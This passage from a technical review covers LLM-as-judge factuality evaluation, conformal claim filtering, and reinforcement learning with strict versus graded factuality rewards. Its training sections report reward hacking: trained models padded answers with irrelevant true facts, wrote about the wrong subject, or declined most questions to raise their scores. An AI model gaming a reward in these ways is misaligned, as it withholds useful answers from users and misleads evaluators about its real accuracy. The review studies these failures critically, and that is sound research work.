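where N is the number of responses the judge scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good responses that people labelled in order to estimate f and r. For o1-preview, the margin of error grows from about 3 percentage points to about 17. Most of that comes from having only 62 ungrounded responses in the judge test, and scoring more responses with the same judge would hardly reduce it.

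Lee and colleagues estimate that an evaluator using the judge in their example, with a measured score of 30%, needs about 200 human-labelled responses to get a 95% interval narrower than 10 points, however many responses the judge scores. They recommend labelling a small pilot set of about ten responses of each kind, then labelling more of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty.

### When the correction breaks down

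The formula can give impossible scores. If the measured score p is higher than r, the corrected score exceeds 100%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash's rates from the second FACTS judge test, this would happen to any model it passed more than 83% of the time. If p is below f, the corrected score is negative. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) describes this second problem for medical tests. Small excesses can arise by chance, but a large one suggests the judge behaves differently on the new responses.

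Another problem is a judge that barely distinguishes good responses from bad ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) requires r − f to be nonzero for the method to work, but even a small nonzero value makes the corrected score very sensitive to changes in the measured score. For GPT-4o with one verdict per response, r − f was 5.3 points, so a one-point change in the measured score would move the corrected score by 19 points.

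The rates also have to come from whole responses. Someone who put the claim-level rates from the 20-claim example (97% and 20%) into the formula would change the measured 41% to 28%, when the true figure is 70%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor transaction agents, warns against a similar mismatch, because its catch rate was for types of error while the judge's reports were for turns in a conversation. In its main example, the judge reported no errors. The formula can't correct this result, because a judge that raises no false alarms can report zero whether there are no errors or it misses them all. Only independent human labels can distinguish the two cases.

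The rates for the strict label depend on response length, so using one set of rates for several models saves labelling but can miscorrect their scores. Suppose an evaluator measures r and f on responses of 10 claims, getting 73.7% and 15.2%, and applies them to a model that writes 20 claims per response and never makes an error. The checker passes 54.4% of its responses, and the formula corrects this to 67% instead of 100%. f also depends on how many unsupported claims the bad responses contain, since a checker is much less likely to pass a response with five than a response with one.

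Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a case in which correcting two models' scores with shared rates made the better model look worse, with an interval that excluded the true value. In the biology part of MMLU-Pro, a test of exam-style questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. In simulations with a weak judge, a large enough difference in J between the models made the corrected comparison worse than the uncorrected one. These results are about correct answers, not attribution, but strict labels seem more exposed to the problem because response length differs so much between models.

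A safer method uses human labels for responses from the model under test. Suppose people label 200 of a model's responses and pass 72%, while the judge passes 44% of those 200 and 41% of the model's other responses. The judge's pass rate is 3 points lower on the other responses, so the simplest version of the method lowers the human pass rate to 69%. PPI++, the version that Fiedler tested, multiplies the 3-point adjustment by a factor chosen to reduce the variance. It was much more stable than the shared correction, but it requires new human labels for every model.

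### How well people agree

These corrections treat human labels as correct, but people also make mistakes. In the AIS study by Rashkin and colleagues, five annotators judged each output. Two authors, acting as experts, also judged 50 examples from each of two tasks.

| Task | Pairs of annotators who agreed | Annotators who agreed with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 89% | 86% |
| Answers in conversations (QReCC) | 89% | 78% |
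| Conversations based on Wikipedia | 88% | not measured |
| Descriptions of tables | 92% | not measured |

If annotators' mistakes were independent, 89% agreement would mean that each annotator was right about 94% of the time, and a majority of five would almost never be wrong. But on the conversational answers, annotators agreed with each other considerably more than with the experts, so they probably shared some mistakes or a more lenient standard, which a majority vote can't correct.

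Most of the disagreements involved vague text, and the experts were usually stricter. For example, one response said that John Mayer had created a charitable fund, but the relevant sentence in the source passage gave the founder's name only as "Mayer". The annotators accepted the response, but the experts did not, because "Mayer" might have been someone else. The annotators' answer seems reasonable, since the passage later says that the fund auctions John Mayer items. Experts are therefore not always a better standard, and an evaluator who wants consistent labels needs a written rule for such cases.

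Agreement on whether a summary was understandable was much worse. Annotators agreed with the experts on 60% of the news summaries, which is no better than chance given how often each answer was chosen. This affects the final score because annotators judged attribution only for outputs they could understand.

Smaller units can make human scores more consistent. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) had three annotators score the same 120 long summaries in two ways. One score was a rating of the whole summary on a scale. The other was the average of labels marking each clause as faithful to the source or not. For summaries of science fiction stories, the standard deviation between annotators' scores was 18.5 points out of 100 for whole summaries and 6.8 for clauses. Across all the summaries, it was 14.0 for whole summaries and 7.8 for clauses.

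This is good evidence for averaging clause labels, but not for the strict rule. An average is steadier partly because changing one label barely moves it. Under the strict rule, two annotators who disagree about a single clause can give the whole summary opposite labels. Krishna and colleagues' whole-summary ratings also don't show how well annotators would agree on a single yes-or-no label, because those ratings used scales of 1 to 100 or 1 to 5.

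Krishna and colleagues found that labelling a random half of the clauses ranked the summaries in almost the same order as labelling all of them (a Kendall correlation of 0.89, where 1 means an identical order). An evaluator using the strict rule can't save work this way, because if a summary has only one unsupported clause, a random half would miss it half of the time.

### Wrong labels in the test sets

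Researchers measure a checker's error rates against human-labelled test sets, so wrong labels in those sets distort the error rates and any correction that uses them. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for wrong labels in 1,749 examples from 14 test sets. Each example paired a statement with a document that might support it. Four language models checked every example. If a model disagreed with the human label and three further judges found no fault in its reasoning, two of the researchers examined the example by hand.

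Of the 344 examples examined, 117 had the wrong label, 159 were ambiguous, and the models were wrong about the other 68. In the full set, 6.7% of examples were therefore mislabelled and 9.1% were ambiguous. The true rates could be higher, because the method can't find a wrong label that all four models agree with.

Many of the corrections changed a statement's label from unsupported to supported. Among examples from one set of news summaries, the number labelled "not attributable" fell from 47 to 21, while the number labelled "attributable" rose from 47 to 62. Under the original labels, a checker that correctly accepted these statements would have been counted as missing errors.

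The ranking of checkers also changed when Seo and colleagues corrected the labels and removed ambiguous examples. MiniCheck had led OpenAI's o1 by 73.4 to 72.7 on macro-F1, but afterwards o1 led by 85.4 to 81.2. The cleaning may favour large language models a little, because a label could be reviewed only if one of them disagreed with it. However, the ranking left out the four models used to flag labels for review.

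Small checkers still make many mistakes on the cleaned set. *SEVA* (Yuan, Nian and colleagues, 2026) lists scores of 81 for MiniCheck and about 84 for ClearCheck, another specialised model. It reports 69 for its own smaller model, which also explains its verdicts. A checker that accepted 84% of supported claims would pass only 17% of fully supported responses with ten claims. Ordinary responses should be easier to check than the cleaned set, because Seo and colleagues removed statements that closely copied their source.

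An evaluator can clean up a test set by removing ambiguous examples, but can't as easily remove ambiguous claims from a response. In one example, a document mentions "United" and the statement says "Red Devils", a nickname for Manchester United. Whether the document supports the statement depends on what the checker is expected to know. Other examples depend on whether 1,000.3 can be reported as 1,000. If one claim in eleven were ambiguous, about 60% of ten-claim responses would contain at least one ambiguous claim, and some of their strict labels would depend on how the checker resolved it.

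Some apparent mistakes arise because the human and the checker had different tasks or different evidence. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) planted false claims in source passages and recorded whether answers repeated them. Judges sometimes flagged answers that had avoided the planted claim. People reviewed 25 of these flags and found none that was clearly a false alarm. In 22, the judge had found a different, real error. Li and colleagues analysed more than 300 of GPT-3.5's mistakes on AttributionBench and traced about 27% to annotators seeing the whole web page while the model saw only an extract. An evaluator should therefore review a sample of a judge's supposed mistakes before using them in a correction.

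### Remedies and their costs

An evaluator can reduce checkers' mistakes by rechecking some claims. The table shows the results of several procedures on responses of 20 claims, when the checker wrongly rejects 3% of supported claims and misses 20% of unsupported ones. The results depend on the assumptions that mistakes in repeated checks are independent and that a human reviewer is always right.

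| Procedure | Fully supported response passes | Response with one unsupported claim fails | Automatic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check each claim once | 54% | 89% | 20 |
| Recheck accepted claims, and fail a claim if either check rejects it | 30% | 99% | about 39 |
| Recheck flagged claims, and fail a claim only if both checks reject it | 98% | 65% | about 21 |
| Take a majority of three checkers on each claim | 95% | 90% | about 41 |
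| Have a person review the flagged claim when there is only one | 88% | 82% | 20 |

Rechecking flagged claims takes little work because there are few of them, and it removes nearly all the false rejections, but it lets more real errors through. Rechecking accepted claims catches more errors but also rejects more correct responses. The last prompt in Jacovi and colleagues' test came closer to this second approach. It had the judge compare each sentence with the excerpt it had quoted, and the judge had to quote excerpts only for sentences it considered supported or contradicted. GPT-4o's false acceptances fell from 32% to 18%, but the share of grounded responses it rejected rose from 17% to 39%.

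Using the majority verdict of three checkers reduces both kinds of mistake. The third needs to check only the claims on which the first two disagree, so the number of checks roughly doubles instead of tripling. But the benefit depends on the checkers having different weaknesses. Three copies of the same model will often misread the same sentence in the same way, and even different models may make some of the same mistakes.

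FACTS Grounding also uses several judges because a single judge could favour its own developer's models. Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own outputs an average of 3.23 percentage points higher than other models' outputs. Averaging the judges' scores reduces this bias but doesn't make the label for any one response more accurate. If the two judges in the second version made independent mistakes, requiring both to accept a response would cut false acceptances to about 17%, but would also reject about 39% of grounded responses.

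Human review is most useful for responses that fail because of a single flagged claim. In the 20-claim example, about three quarters of the fully supported responses that wrongly fail have only one flagged claim, so reviewing that claim corrects the label for most of them. The review also causes a few more responses that contain an unsupported claim to pass, when the checker missed that claim and flagged a supported one instead. A reviewer who reads the rest of the response might catch the error, but that takes longer.

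For the 1,000 responses in the earlier example, a person would have to review about 390 claims. Seo and colleagues needed about four minutes per example, so this would take 26 hours, compared with more than 1,300 hours to check all 20,000 claims by hand. Li and colleagues quote a rate of $15 an hour for about 15 examples, which would put the cost of the review at around $390. The review would raise the measured strict score from 41% to 67%, close to the true 70%. The evaluator should also review a random sample of the responses that passed, because reviewing only failures cannot reveal an unsupported claim that the checker accepted.

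## Using the strict rule to filter answers and train models

Besides reporting factuality labels, developers can use them to change what readers receive. They can delete doubtful claims until the rest of the response should pass the strict rule, or train a model by rewarding responses that pass. In both cases, a response can pass by saying less.

### Filtering a response to a chosen error rate

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, describe a filter that leaves only correct claims with a probability the developer chooses. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a cutoff from labelled examples. The steps are:

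1. Collect n responses to typical prompts, split them into claims, and label each claim as correct or incorrect.
2. Give every claim a confidence score. The most successful score in the paper has GPT-4 write five more responses to the prompt and counts how often they support the claim.
3. For each response, record the score of its highest-scoring incorrect claim, or 0 if all its claims are correct.
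4. Sort the n recorded scores from lowest to highest. The cutoff is the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable failure rate.
5. In each new response, delete the claims that score at or below the cutoff, and have a language model join the rest into prose.

Suppose a developer accepts a failure rate of 20% and has nine labelled responses, with recorded scores of 0, 0.31, 0.42, 0.55, 0.58, 0.63, 0.70, 0.82 and 0.91. Since 10 × 0.8 = 8, the cutoff is the eighth score, 0.82. If the false reopening date in the Harrow Bridge response scores 0.64 and the correct bridge length scores 0.78, the filter deletes both. It keeps the other four claims, which score above 0.82.

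A filtered response is entirely correct if its own highest-scoring incorrect claim was at or below the cutoff. If the new response comes from the same mix as the nine labelled ones, its recorded score is equally likely to fall in any of ten positions, so the chance of this is 8 in 10. In general,

P(every remaining claim is correct) ≥ 1 − α.

This holds even if the confidence scores are random, but the cutoff would then be so high that little text would remain.

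The guarantee also holds for any definition of "correct" that the labels apply consistently. If the labels record support from a source, the filtered responses pass the strict rule at the chosen rate. Mohri and Hashimoto tried a looser target, in which only a set share of the remaining claims (70% for biographies) had to be correct, but found it helped only a little.

### How much text the filter removes

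Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 GPT-4 responses from each of three test sets. For biographies, filtering raised the share of entirely correct responses from about 25% to 80%, but removed around half of the claims. For questions typed into Google, it raised the share by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims. For mathematics problems, the gain was similar, but filtering removed only a tenth of the claims.

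Filtering removed every claim from a biography of a Colombian high jumper, and the resulting version recommended a search engine instead. Another response listed four people called John Estes, but the filtered version described only a blues guitarist, so readers would not learn that there were others.

A true claim can narrowly miss the cutoff. In an example from *IntroConformal* (2026), which applies the method to image descriptions, the true claim that there is a wine glass on the table scored 0.927, and the cutoff was 0.940.

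The filter can also delete every claim in a response, and an empty response passes by convention. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the filter on models that answer from supplied reference texts, and found that empty responses made it look better than it was at high targets. For example, if 90 of 100 filtered responses pass but 40 are empty, only 50 of the 60 non-empty responses pass, or 83%. They therefore propose also reporting the share of responses that aren't empty, the pass rate among those, and whether the remaining text is enough to answer the question.

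### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee assumes that the labelled and new responses are exchangeable, meaning that they come from the same mix of prompts and models. It also assumes that the labels are correct and that joining the remaining claims into prose adds no errors.

Chen and colleagues deliberately violated the first assumption. When they set the cutoff using labelled responses from GPT-4 and applied it to another model's responses, the pass rate could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding the same proportion of false claims to the labelled set brought the pass rate back to the target, but filtering then left many more responses empty. A developer who changes the model, or whose users start asking different questions, should therefore label new responses and reset the cutoff.

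Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee applies only on average over prompts. A 90% pass rate could mean 95% on four fifths of the prompts and 70% on the rest. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) found this kind of gap in biographies, where filtered responses were substantially less reliable for people who probably appear less often in the training data.

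The guarantee is also an average over possible labelled sets. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 responses in half, using one half to set the cutoff and the other to test it. The pass rate had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the splits. The small test halves probably caused some of this variation, but a developer who labels 25 responses once and keeps the resulting cutoff should not expect to hit the target exactly.

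### Later versions of the filter

Cherian and colleagues adjust the method so that the guarantee holds within chosen groups of prompts, such as medical topics. They also let the guaranteed probability vary. When GPT-3.5 answered a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required deleting nearly everything, while a 63% guarantee kept almost the whole answer. They set the level for each prompt to try to keep at least 70% of the claims, and report it to the reader. This is more transparent than giving an unfiltered answer, but a 63% guarantee still allows a 37% chance of an error, which is high for medical advice.

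Better confidence scores reduce this trade-off. Cherian and colleagues learned how to combine four scores, which let them keep an average of 39% of claims at the 90% level, compared with 24% for the score based on repeated responses.

*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) also provides a separate guarantee for each group. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) uses each prompt to predict how high its cutoff should be, then rescales the claim scores to match.

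Reasoning needs a different rule because each step depends on earlier ones. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, GPT-4 had to add three powers of the imaginary number i and got one wrong. The filter removed the wrong step and the final answer, which left a correct but unfinished solution. If it had kept the answer, which relied on that step, the reader could not have followed the argument.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this by requiring the remaining steps to make sense in order. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that this method requires knowing which steps depend on which, and that this information may not be available in practice.

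*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) samples whole responses from those whose claims score well, instead of deleting claims. This method met its correctness targets with more useful responses than deletion produced, especially when the claims depended heavily on one another.

### How well confidence scores separate true claims from false ones

All of these filters remove less text when true claims score higher than false ones. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* compares many scores on responses from five models. One of the simplest scores was also among the best. To compute it, the model writes ten more responses to the same prompt, a small language model estimates the probability that each one implies the claim, and the claim's score is the average of these probabilities. Using more than five extra responses made almost no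 difference.

The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models for the best type of score. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct unit scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Unit | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 0.73 to 0.80 | 0.67 to 0.72 |
| Sentences | 0.65 to 0.72 | 0.57 to 0.67 |

Filtering claims is better than filtering sentences, partly because deleting a sentence with both true and false claims removes the true ones too. In the biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of claims were correct but only 46% of sentences were.

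When the researchers kept only the higher-scoring half of that model's biography claims, the share that was correct rose from 72% to about 90%. The filter removed about 23 false claims and 27 true ones out of every 100. The model wrote roughly 25 claims per response, so about 12 would remain. If errors were independent, only 28% of the filtered responses would be entirely correct.

The scores are also poor estimates of probability, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of being correct. The conformal filter avoids this problem because it sets its cutoff from labelled responses.

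In the comparison, a response's lowest claim score predicted its quality less well than the average score did, with correlations 0.10 to 0.17 lower. This is limited evidence against the strict rule because the researchers measured quality as the share of correct units, which favours the average. The result doesn't show which score better predicts whether every claim is correct.

### All-or-nothing and graded rewards

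In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a prompt, a judge gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. The reward can be either the share of supported claims or the strict label.

| Response | Supported claims | Share reward | Strict reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 20 claims, 1 wrong | 19 | 0.95 | 0 |
| B: 5 claims, none wrong | 5 | 1 | 1 |
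| C: 20 claims, 10 wrong | 10 | 0.50 | 0 |

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. With the share reward, A gets +0.59, B gets +0.82 and C gets −1.41, so training makes A more likely. With the strict reward, B gets +1.41 while A and C both get −0.71, so training discourages A as much as C.

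If every response in the group contains an error, all the strict rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This will happen often when a weak model writes long responses.

The share reward has a different weakness, because a model can raise it by adding easy claims instead of correcting errors. Adding 20 claims such as "Bridges carry traffic" raises A's share reward from 0.95 to 0.975, while its strict reward stays at 0. However, the model can earn the full strict reward by deleting A's wrong claim, by deleting everything except one safe claim, or by declining to answer.

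### An experiment with a binary reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, with each kind of reward. The graded reward was the share of claims that VeriScore, the splitting method described earlier, labeled as supported. For the binary reward, a judge model compared the whole response with web pages retrieved for the prompt, and gave 0 if it found any contradiction and 1 otherwise. This is looser than the strict rule, because a response can score 1 with claims that are unsupported but not contradicted.

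| Qwen3-8B | Before training | Graded reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims in long responses | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Incorrect answers to short questions | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average of ten general tests | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

The binary reward did somewhat better than the graded reward on long responses and much better on short questions, and it hardly affected helpfulness. The graded reward lowered helpfulness considerably. Chen, Asai and colleagues explain that the model learned to raise the share of its claims that were supported by adding irrelevant facts and broad statements that were almost certain to be true. A third reward, based on a language model's ratings of general quality, increased the share of incorrect claims to 65.4%.

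In biographies, the binary reward reduced the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The biographies therefore got shorter mostly by leaving out incorrect claims. The average biography still had about five incorrect claims, so few biographies would pass the strict rule. This may be partly because the test counted unsupported claims as incorrect, while the reward penalized only contradictions.

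On short questions about obscure facts, the trained model declined to answer 55% of the time. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22% to 40%, but the share of all questions it answered correctly fell slightly, from about 20% to 18%. Training had not removed its knowledge of the answers, since its accuracy was unchanged when the researchers required it to guess.

The model stayed helpful because training also included a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from its original behaviour. Declining to answer always gets a reward of 1, while an answer gets 1 only if it is right, so training on the reward alone would teach the model to decline every question. When the researchers made the penalty too weak, the model wrote very short, uninformative responses and its helpfulness score fell. They also stopped training if the score on any of the general tests fell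 by more than 10%, which partly explains why those scores stayed stable.

The binary reward also judged whole responses and looked only for contradictions, so the comparison changed more than whether the reward was binary or graded. Converting the VeriScore reward to pass or fail with a 50% threshold still reduced helpfulness. Rewarding the share of claims without contradictions led to less relevant responses. Neither test isolates the effect of the strict rule, since a response can pass the 50% threshold with nearly half its claims unsupported.

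### A stricter reward and shorter answers

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* comes closer to testing the strict rule. Its reward for long answers is 1 if every claim is supported and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 for formatting errors and up to 0.2 for giving too little information. The table shows Qwen3-4B before and after training. The last column multiplies the number of claims by the share of claims that are supported.

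| Test | Fully supported responses | Supported share of claims | Claims per response | Supported claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding | 47% → 79% | 84% → 93% | 8.5 → 4.2 | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| Biographies | 5% → 44% | 29% → 76% | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| LongFact | 38% → 73% | 90% → 97% | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 |

On FACTS Grounding, the trained model made only a little over half as many supported claims as before training. Shorter answers alone would have raised its strict score from 47% to about 69% if errors were independent, so greater accuracy may account for only about 10 of the 32 points gained. The judge model that supplied the rewards also graded this test, which could exaggerate the gain, while another model graded the other two tests.

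The higher strict score for biographies also includes refusals, which count as fully supported. The trained model declined about 30% of these requests. If all those refusals passed, only about 20% of its other responses did (14 of every 70). MiMo-7B, the other model in the study, refused about 20% of requests, and its highest strict score was 21.2%, so nearly all its passes could be refusals.

The effect on coverage also depended on what the judge checked during training. In the version shown, it checked a summary of the model's reasoning. When it checked only the final answer, the strict score for biographies was almost the same, at 44.0%, but the model gave just 2.7 supported claims per biography.

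The penalty for giving too little information was probably too small to prevent this. A bare answer loses at most 0.2, so adding detail raises the expected reward only if it lowers the chance of passing by less than 20 percentage points. If 2% of claims are unsupported and errors are independent, a response with 5 claims passes 90% of the time and one with 20 claims passes 67% of the time. That is a drop of 23 points, so the shorter response has the higher expected reward. The training also had no KL penalty, which may explain why supported claims fell so much more on two of these tests than in the biographies by Chen, Asai and colleagues.

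The researchers tried two other ways to restore detail. Rewarding responses that a judge found more informative than the original model's did not increase the number of claims. Directly rewarding the number of claims increased it, but gave the lowest accuracy on all three tests. The researchers did not run a general test of helpfulness, so it is hard to say how much the shorter answers would have bothered users.

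They also compared the strict reward with a graded reward, the share of claims that are supported, using the same claim labels for both. This is the cleanest comparison of the two rewards, and the results differed little. The graded reward gave slightly better accuracy per claim and a limited advantage at the response level. The choice between strict and graded rewards may therefore matter less than other parts of the training, such as the judge's instructions and the KL penalty.

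### Well-supported answers about the wrong subject

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five published training methods. None of them uses the strict rule on long answers. To compare the methods fairly, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each one. The table shows the results for 490 biographies.

| Method | What the training rewards | Claims | Supported claims | Supported share |
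|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | nothing further | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35% |
| FLAME | a higher supported share | 23.5 | 10.6 | 34% |
| FactAlign | an above-average F1@100, and supported sentences | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34% |
| KnowRL | correct short answers, or refusals | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28% |
| FactGRPO | supported claims divided by total claims plus one | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34% |
| FAITH | short answers that match what the model seems to know | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37% |

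None of the methods substantially improved on the untrained model. FAITH had the highest share of supported claims only because its average biography shrank from 274 words to 3. FactGRPO had a small but statistically significant gain on one measure, F1@K, after the researchers removed irrelevant claims.

These results are limited evidence against the methods because Amatya and colleagues trained each model once, adjusted only a small set of added parameters, and gave FactGRPO about a tenth of its original training. This may be why they found no benefit from FactGRPO, while Chen, Asai and colleagues cut incorrect claims by a third with the similar VeriScore reward.

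FactGRPO uses a graded reward that can favour true but useless text. The reward is mainly S / (n + 1), where S is the number of supported claims and n is the total number of claims. In the earlier example, response A gets 0.90, B gets 0.83 and C gets 0.48, so this reward ranks A first, unlike the strict reward. But when every claim is supported, the reward rises with the number of claims, from 0.50 for one to 0.95 for 20, whether or not they answer the question.

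Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do. This response scored 0.93 for factuality. When asked about a humorist named Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple (0.84), and when asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, it wrote a biography of the singer Kiri Te Kanawa (0.67).

These responses came from a run without the reward's relevance term. Adding the term made no measurable difference, because it was worth at most 0.1. Supported but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, which is at the low end of the range for the methods that wrote long answers. This short training run therefore doesn't seem to have increased such claims, even though the reward gives credit for them.

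The strict reward would not have prevented the answer about garden designers. A response with 13 claims, all supported, would earn a score of 0.93 and pass the strict rule. A developer therefore needs a separate relevance check, like the eligibility filter in FACTS Grounding, that can cancel the whole reward instead of adding a small bonus.

Refusals can make a trained model look better in a similar way. KnowRL's reward is 2 for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If a model has probability p of being right, the expected reward for answering is 3p − 1, so declining has the higher expected reward whenever p is below two thirds. On 500 difficult questions, the published version of the model declined 93% of the time, compared with 10% before training. Its reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because the measure excludes refusals, but the number of correct answers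 fell from nine to two.

FLAME reported that its training did not reduce helpfulness. When Amatya and colleagues repeated the training on the original 70-billion-parameter model, they reproduced the factuality gain, but a judge preferred the new model's answers to those of a conventionally trained one only 37.7% of the time, compared with the published 51.2%. They had to use their own reward models because the originals were unreleased, and they used a newer judge, so they could not tell how much of the difference came from the method.
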